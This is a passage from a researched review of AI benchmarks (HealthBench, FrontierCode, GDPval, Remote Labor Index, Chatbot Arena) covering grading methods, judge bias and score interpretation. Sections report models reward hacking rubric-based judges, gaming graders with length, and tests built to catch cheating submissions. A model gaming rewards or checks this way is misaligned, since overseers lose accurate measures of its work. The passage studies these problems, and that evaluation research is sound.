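OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations came from synthetic generation and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. OpenAI selected them partly for difficulty.

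Liu and Liu (2025) write in *Dissecting HealthBench* that most of the conversations are synthetic, though they give no figure. They warn that such conversations may lack the idioms, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real patients. About 85 percent of HealthBench's conversations are in English, and a quarter have 18 words or fewer. Because the collection is mostly synthetic and selected for difficulty, it can't show how often people ask about each topic, although Liu and Liu think the frequent mentions of allergic reactions, dehydration and pregnancy reflect public concerns. A HealthBench score is better evidence of how a model handles hard cases than of how often it fails ordinary users.

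By Inspect Evals' count, 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness and 33 percent accuracy. Another 16 percent concern context, such as asking for missing details. Clear communication accounts for 8 percent and following instructions for 4 percent.

### How well the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the judge and checked it against 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. It measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians gave a "met" verdict 77 percent of the time, so a judge that always returned "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

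*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, agreeing with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707. The result was less favorable in a smaller comparison in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan. On 52 of the original cases, judges working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728.

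These checks used only 34 criteria, which apply to many conversations and which physicians had already agreed were important. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, and agreement on those could well be lower. Single-conversation criteria made up 85 percent of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* used to grade Google's AI Overviews.

Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5 percent of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness were not the main reason. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller conversations might therefore make grading more consistent, but only slightly, because this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation. They would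 also be less realistic if patients leave out details as often as programmers do.

Replacing the judge can change the scores considerably. Inspect Evals tested three cheap judges against the physicians' verdicts, found no significant difference between them, and used GPT-4o mini. The table compares the resulting scores, on samples of 250 conversations, with those OpenAI published.

| Model | HealthBench, published | HealthBench, rerun | Hard, published | Hard, rerun |
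|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The rerun has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance can't explain Claude's rise on the hard subset. The new judge is the most likely cause, although the rerun also used a later version of Gemini. The models' scores are closer together in the rerun, and o1 no longer leads Claude. A HealthBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

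### The worst of several answers

A patient usually sees one answer, so an average can hide a serious risk. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 16 attempts is 81 percent. HealthBench includes a worst-of-n score, in which the model answers the same question n times and only the lowest score counts. This is roughly the opposite of pass@k. TechRound reports that with 16 attempts the worst score could be a third below the average. With that gap, a model that averaged 0.60 would have a worst score of 0.40.

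Part of such a drop may come from the judge. If it gives slightly different scores to equally good answers, the lowest of 16 scores will be below the average.

### When physicians write the answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, and gave some of them a model's answers to work from. The scores below come from Inspect Evals' summary of the original paper.

| Who wrote the answer | Score |
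|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 0.13 |
| Physicians with answers from September 2024 models | 0.31 |
| Physicians with answers from April 2025 models | 0.48 |
| April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved the older models' answers by editing them, but did not improve the newer models' answers. The answers physicians wrote unaided score 0.13. If OpenAI had used them as references, a similarity metric would have given its highest marks to the answers that most resembled them.

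The scores don't show that physicians know less medicine than the models, since physicians also wrote the criteria. OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot. The rubrics also reward covering many points, which favors a model that writes several paragraphs over a doctor who writes three sentences. The shorter answer may serve some patients better, but the benchmark can't determine whether it does.

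An expert's answer can still help in writing a rubric. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from online consultations in China, a model drafts criteria from the doctor's original reply. Physicians then revise or remove any that are too specific to that reply. The rubric also limits the answer's length, because the consultation service restricts how much its doctors can write.

### HealthBench Professional

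Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 percent and o3 scored 59.8 percent. Later in 2025, GPT-5 scored 67.2 percent, and 46.2 percent on the hard subset, according to the company. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own use of models for consultations, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians decided how to grade each example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

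The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The physicians did much better relative to the models than in 2025, perhaps because the tasks are closer to their normal work. The selection of examples may also have helped the physicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. OpenAI built the test and ran its own product on it, but published the data, so other researchers can check the result.

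### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

In HealthBench, an answer can make up for a serious omission by meeting enough other criteria. FrontierCode prevents this by dividing criteria into blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. A submission that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

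Suppose four criteria have weights of 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the first two are blockers. A submission that meets both blockers and the last criterion gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 out of 10. FrontierCode gives 0 to a submission that misses the first blocker but meets the other three criteria, even though their weights also add up to 7.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how Cognition built the first version with more than 20 developers who maintain well-known open-source projects. Each spent over 40 hours on every task they contributed. The 150 tasks come with short instructions, about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, and the project's usual rules for contributors. FrontierCode checks several aspects of each submission:

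| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Running tests, adapted to the submission if necessary |
| Whether it breaks anything or violates formatting rules | Running the project's own commands |
| Whether the model's new tests are meaningful | Running them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Whether it changes only what it should | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model judge |
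| Code quality | A model judge with written instructions |

A language model edits the tests or the surrounding code to match the names and error messages in the submission, so that working code isn't rejected over details such as a function's name. The tests then run as usual. But incorrect code could pass if the model edits away a difference that matters.

Each author also has to test their own rubric. First they act as a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with incomplete or incorrect code. If they succeed, the rubric has a gap. Then they write a valid solution unlike their reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100 percent, and a Cognition researcher reviews the task.

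Lu and colleagues say the process makes FrontierCode's error rate 81 percent lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Their announcement is inconsistent about what the 81 percent measures. In one place it refers to false positives, and in another to all grading errors, compared with "other leading benchmarks".

### The latest FrontierCode scores

The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks. By October the best score on version 1.1 was 54.6 percent, and Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its tasks come from 55 percent more projects and have 43 percent more blockers. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code than those in version 1.1. New criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere, even if the instructions don't mention the other places.

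| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | −26.5 |

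Some of the fall in scores between versions could come from the scoring rule. Suppose each blocker has an independent 3 percent chance of wrongly rejecting good code. With five blockers, 14 percent of fully acceptable submissions would score zero, and with seven, 19 percent. A benchmark with more blockers therefore needs more accurate checks on each one. Cognition doesn't report this error rate for version 2.0.

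Cognition's review also found faults in the human code. In 80 percent of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and in one case an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged code. SWE-bench treats a merged fix as correct by definition, so its makers would have had no reason to look for such faults.

### Whose standards the criteria express

One FrontierCode task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but a blocker requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING`, so the submission scores zero.

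The rule is practical because if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the warning will be split between two places. But another maintainer might merge the code and correct it later, and METR's maintainers rejected many human patches that their projects had already merged. A score of zero is a false negative for a buyer who mainly wants working software.

*GAPS* (2025) makes a similar objection to HealthBench, arguing that physicians wrote and weighted its criteria without linking them to medical evidence or explaining why one point matters more than another. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about clinical matters, guidelines supported 881 (89 percent) and contradicted 28.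 So most of the criteria are more than personal taste, but this doesn't justify their weights. A guideline may support both giving fluids and calling for help without showing why one should be worth 7 points and the other 10.

### Judges that favor their own answers

Judge models can favor their own outputs even when they grade separate yes-or-no criteria, which leave them less freedom than an overall rating does. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text follows a formatting rule. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to mark it as passing if they had written it. On HealthBench, this bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

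A shift of that size could matter for HealthBench's original ranking. An OpenAI model was the judge, and OpenAI's o3 led Grok 3 by only 6 points, 0.60 to 0.54.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the other judges did. The judges also favored other models from their own family by about the same amount. For seven of the eight judges, the bias remained when the researchers removed the rubric, so the rubric wasn't causing it. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names is not a remedy. A safer approach is to exclude a model's verdicts on its own family, as Liu and colleagues partly did with summaries.

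### Models that learn to satisfy the rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a judge applies the rubric to each attempt, and the score becomes the reward. The model can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific requests, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. They counted the judge's decision as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

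On medical requests, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were merely implied, and accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. For example, if a criterion required a drug's name and dose, a judge might accept the name alone.

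The problem showed up on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside test. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

But a better judge didn't fix the rubrics. When training used the stronger judge, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of requests, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Model judges usually favor long answers, which makes their preference for the original model more convincing.

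*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical models with 4 billion parameters. Training raised their coverage scores but lowered their scores on separate criteria from physicians. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of comparisons, and another in nearly all. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and still failed both of the physicians' criteria.

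This is probably because an extra paragraph may earn points and seldom loses any when the score is a sum. None of the criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had negative points. HealthBench is better protected against this, since about 30 percent of its criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to avoid. These experiments used fairly small models, and other models judged most of the results, so they don't show how much patients would notice.

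Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training starts. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality fall while the total score rises, because models concentrate on the aspects with the most criteria. Its method compares answers on each aspect separately, which led to steadier improvement in tests on chat, science and medicine.

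### Private tasks and a maker that sells agents

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, which makes it harder for other developers to train on them. A model can still look for solutions online, so any run that Cognition flags for unfair use of the internet has scored zero since version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Keeping the tasks private also prevents outsiders from auditing them the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. The scores on Epoch AI's page come from Cognition's leaderboard.

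Cognition also competes on its own test. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises that the company's coding model scored 50.0 percent on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, at a much lower price. Seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored less than half that on version 2.0 and dropped from third to sixth among the eight models in the table.

Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and both models' scores fell from version 1.1 of FrontierCode to version 2.0. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new version. This suggests that Cognition had not simply tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks. However, Cognition also designed both versions, and its training could suit its own style of grading. An outside group could test this by having maintainers who had no part in FrontierCode review both models'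 code.

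## GDPval: professional work judged blind against an expert's

In GDPval, a test of office work that OpenAI introduced in 2025, experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. Unlike people who write a rubric, they don't have to predict what a good answer will contain.

### How OpenAI built the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), including finance, healthcare and government. In each sector, the researchers chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages and mostly computer-based work. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Because the researchers chose occupations by wages rather than by what people already ask chatbots, the test also covers work for which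 few people use AI yet.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often some input files, and a deliverable, the finished document, spreadsheet, video or other product. Each went through at least three human reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and input files for 220 of them, five per occupation. The main results come from these 220, which take a professional a median of five hours to complete.

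Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one task, in which an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request describes what each of the five musicians plays and needs to hear. The plan must show their microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers, and number the speakers counterclockwise from one side of the stage.

### The expert's work as an opponent

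A similarity metric would give a model a higher score for putting the icons where the professional put them. GDPval's graders choose the plan that better fulfills the request, so a plan with a different and clearer layout can win. A plan that leaves out the drummer's speaker will probably lose, even if it is neat.

When the professional's work is mediocre, every model's win rate rises because the work is easier to beat, whereas a poor reference answer penalizes better answers. A win rate on GDPval therefore depends on the quality of the professionals' work as well as on the models.

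The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task, and each comparison takes them over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The researchers removed the models' names from the files but did not edit the writing. Some graders could probably guess the source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

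To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues give a verdict 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between experts averaged 71 percent. Two people who chose at random and never declared a tie would average 50 percent, so expert judgement of this kind of work is informative but far from uniform. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

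OpenAI also offers an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. In the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference, Patwardhan and colleagues add that this grader sees a rubric as well as the two deliverables. It agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the evidence that model judges favor their own answers. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. The researchers still recommend grading by human experts.

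### First results and reasons for losing

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025. Experts rated 47.6 percent of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. The original paper called this "just over half" of the tasks, and the conference version corrects it to "just under half". GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0 percent, and GPT-4o, released the year before, had one of 12.5 percent.

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often lost because they didn't follow the instructions. They failed to deliver promised files, ignored the input data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Prompting GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them removed the black squares, cut the share of faulty PowerPoint files to 64 percent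 and raised its win rate by 5 points.

Such gains are real, because a client can't use a slide with the text cut off. But they also show that appearance affects the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 percent of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 46 percent on PDFs, but only 14 percent on plain text, where layout can't help. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so the difference may be due to the type of work rather than the file format.

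A deliverable that loses a comparison can still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they judged about 29 percent unfit for use, including 3 percent that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23 percent of the ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. About half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, these ratings suggest that fewer than a fifth of its deliverables were unfit for use.

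### What it costs to check the work

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, at 1/474 of the cost. Those ratios assume that somebody can use the output without reading it. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also estimate the time needed if an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task when it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the expert's reviewing time, H the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so the estimate is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 minutes, or about 11 percent.

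The arrangement saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28 percent here. Below that, experts spend more time reviewing failures than they save on successes.

The researchers also consider an expert who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w on average. The table shows how many times faster or cheaper each arrangement is than an expert working alone, so a figure below 1 means it is slower or more expensive.

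| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The figures for repeated tries make the strong assumption that the average win rate applies to every attempt at every task. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded on 39 percent of the tasks and always failed on the rest, a second attempt would never help, and the expert would only lose another 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the benefit of retrying, since a professional would improve the request after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

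Other simplifications also bias the result in both directions. The formula assumes that the expert starts over when the model's work loses, although about half of the losing deliverables were usable. It also assumes that reviewers always recognize bad work, which is doubtful when experts agree only 71 percent of the time, and it leaves out the cost of the catastrophic mistakes they miss. The reviewing time comes from graders who could compare the model's version with the professional's, which a reviewer in an office would not have.

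### Scores in 2026

Win rates have risen quickly. A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) gives about 74 percent wins and ties for the best model, based on blind comparisons by experts. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported higher figures:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

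Epoch AI describes GDPval's scoring as blind comparison by experts, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the graders, so it isn't certain that experts produced these figures.

At 84.9 percent, the review formula gives a much larger saving. If GPT-5.5 worked as fast as GPT-5 and reviewing took as long as before, the expected time would fall to about 175 minutes, 2.3 times faster than an expert alone. Even a model that never lost would be only 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. Shortening reviews would therefore save more time from here on than improving the models.

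The available scores for the strongest models of late 2026 compare them with each other rather than with experts. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports other tests of professional work but no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs current models on GDPval's tasks and converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830. The margins of error are about 25 points, so the order of the top three means little.

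On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means Opus 5.5 should win about 82 percent of its comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This isn't a win rate against professionals, because the scale doesn't include their deliverables. Artificial Analysis describes the comparisons as blind but doesn't say that experts judged them.

### How realistic the tasks are

GDPval's tasks are closer to paid work than exam questions are. Professionals rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation, and judged 89 percent of the requests to be about as clear and detailed as real ones.

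But the requests include the full context, whereas an employee often has to find out what the manager wants and where the data are. To test the effect of this context, the researchers cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Coding agents had similar trouble with the shorter requests in RealSWE.

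The model also gets only one attempt and can't ask anyone questions. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, private personal data, a company's own software or extensive unwritten knowledge of the job. Such tasks are a large part of many of the 44 occupations. For example, a lawyer has to get complete instructions from a client before drafting a contract.

No one uses the deliverable afterwards, either. One task asks a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii to write a procedure for booking guest houses. A grader can check that the document is clear and contains the required steps, but a confusing step might go unnoticed until a new employee books the wrong house. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and similar tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they don't think high scores would show that AI can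 take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

### Whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower estimate of what models can do. It uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects range from architecture and animation to audio editing and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

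Evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority of three evaluators judge the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. The researchers had tried rubrics and found that a design could meet the listed criteria and still look unprofessional.

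Evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the models' work improves.

Manus, the best agent in 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, and GPT-5 had 1.7 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 percent and corrupted files in 17.6 percent. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

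In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Human evaluators judged all three. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents now also had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the others' budget, because of its higher price.

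The Center also built a model judge and calibrated it so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators. On the newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human evaluators | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and current agents are often bad at using such programs. The judge still ranked the language models in nearly the right order. Automatic grading of GDPval's tasks may have the same weakness. It may also be more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how close their work comes to a professional's.

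### Why the two figures differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects. A stricter standard can't explain most of this gap, since work passes both tests if it is at least as good as a professional's. Experts also considered most of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables usable, but the model failed more than 98 percent of the freelance projects.

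The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Many of GDPval's deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce by writing text and code. The Remote Labor Index contains far more design, video and 3D work, where the agent has to operate specialized programs and look at or listen to the result to find mistakes. The index has this mix because most freelance work lies outside software and writing, and it excludes some work that models might do well, such as back-end programming.

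Task length probably matters less than one would expect. The freelance projects take people about twice as long as GDPval's tasks, and on GDPval the win rate falls as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as the time a professional had needed increased. Transcribing music is still too hard for the models, though a skilled person can do it quickly, and the models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

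The comparison method may account for part of the gap. A GDPval grader has to rank two deliverables even if both are flawed, so a model can win with work that a client would send back. On the Remote Labor Index, such work should fail. GDPval's graders are specialists who spend over an hour on a comparison, whereas the freelance evaluators have at most 20 minutes and take 11 on average. They might therefore miss subtle errors, which would raise the automation rate.

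The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and it does not let agents revise their work in response to a client's comments. A real client who received the bathroom design could ask for a better 3D model before deciding whether to pay.

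## User votes and real prompts: Chatbot Arena, WildBench and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley. Visitors ask a question and compare two answers to it, whereas the experts who judged GDPval's deliverables had not asked for the work and didn't need it. Letting the person who asked the question judge the answers avoids several problems with reference answers, but it makes the result depend on what visitors notice and like. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when it trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' reactions and had to withdraw it within days.

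### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two models, shown as A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the first nine months. By June 2026 the total had passed 82 million votes.

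A plain win rate would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts each result from the difference between two ratings. On the chess scale that Arena uses:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 in 64 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model used the same formula on a different scale, with a score for each summary instead of each model. The formula also lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, A should beat C 76 percent of the time.

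Chatbot Arena's visitors judge without a reference answer, and they know what they meant by their prompts, which InstructGPT's raters sometimes had to guess. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and such readers easily miss a confident mistake, as the crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT did.

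The ratings also measure models only against each other. As on GDPval, a model can win with unusable work, and if visitors come to expect more from every model, the gaps between ratings may not change.

### Who votes and what they ask

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Most of the researchers work at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the site. The researchers argue that software developers are overrepresented among Arena's visitors, and that visitors pose many puzzles and mathematics questions. A published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents.

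Arena's visitors often send the same or similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 single-message requests that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, the monthly totals fell by a fifth on average. About 7 percent of the requests from December 2024 appeared word for word again in January. A company that receives many of these requests therefore knows part of next month's test. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has limited the influence of the most common prompts since July 2025, which removes about 10 percent of votes. It also discards votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

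The mix of requests changes too. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model that leaves the site early keeps a rating based on the old mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues showed that retiring one model halfway through could change the ranking of the others. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a full list of retired models.

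Small changes to the website can also affect votes. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that visitors favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena now corrects for both effects.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024, many people wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, tests whether the explanation was style. The researchers added four style differences to the formula: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With β for a model's strength, they fitted:

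log(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's, relative to the total in both answers. For example, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, and 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The researchers then normalized these values to make the effects comparable. Each γ measures how strongly its feature influences votes when the models' strengths and the other features are held constant.

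Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises a model's chance of beating an equal one from 50 to 56 percent, which is worth about 43 rating points. The table shows how some models' ranks changed after the adjustment.

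| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
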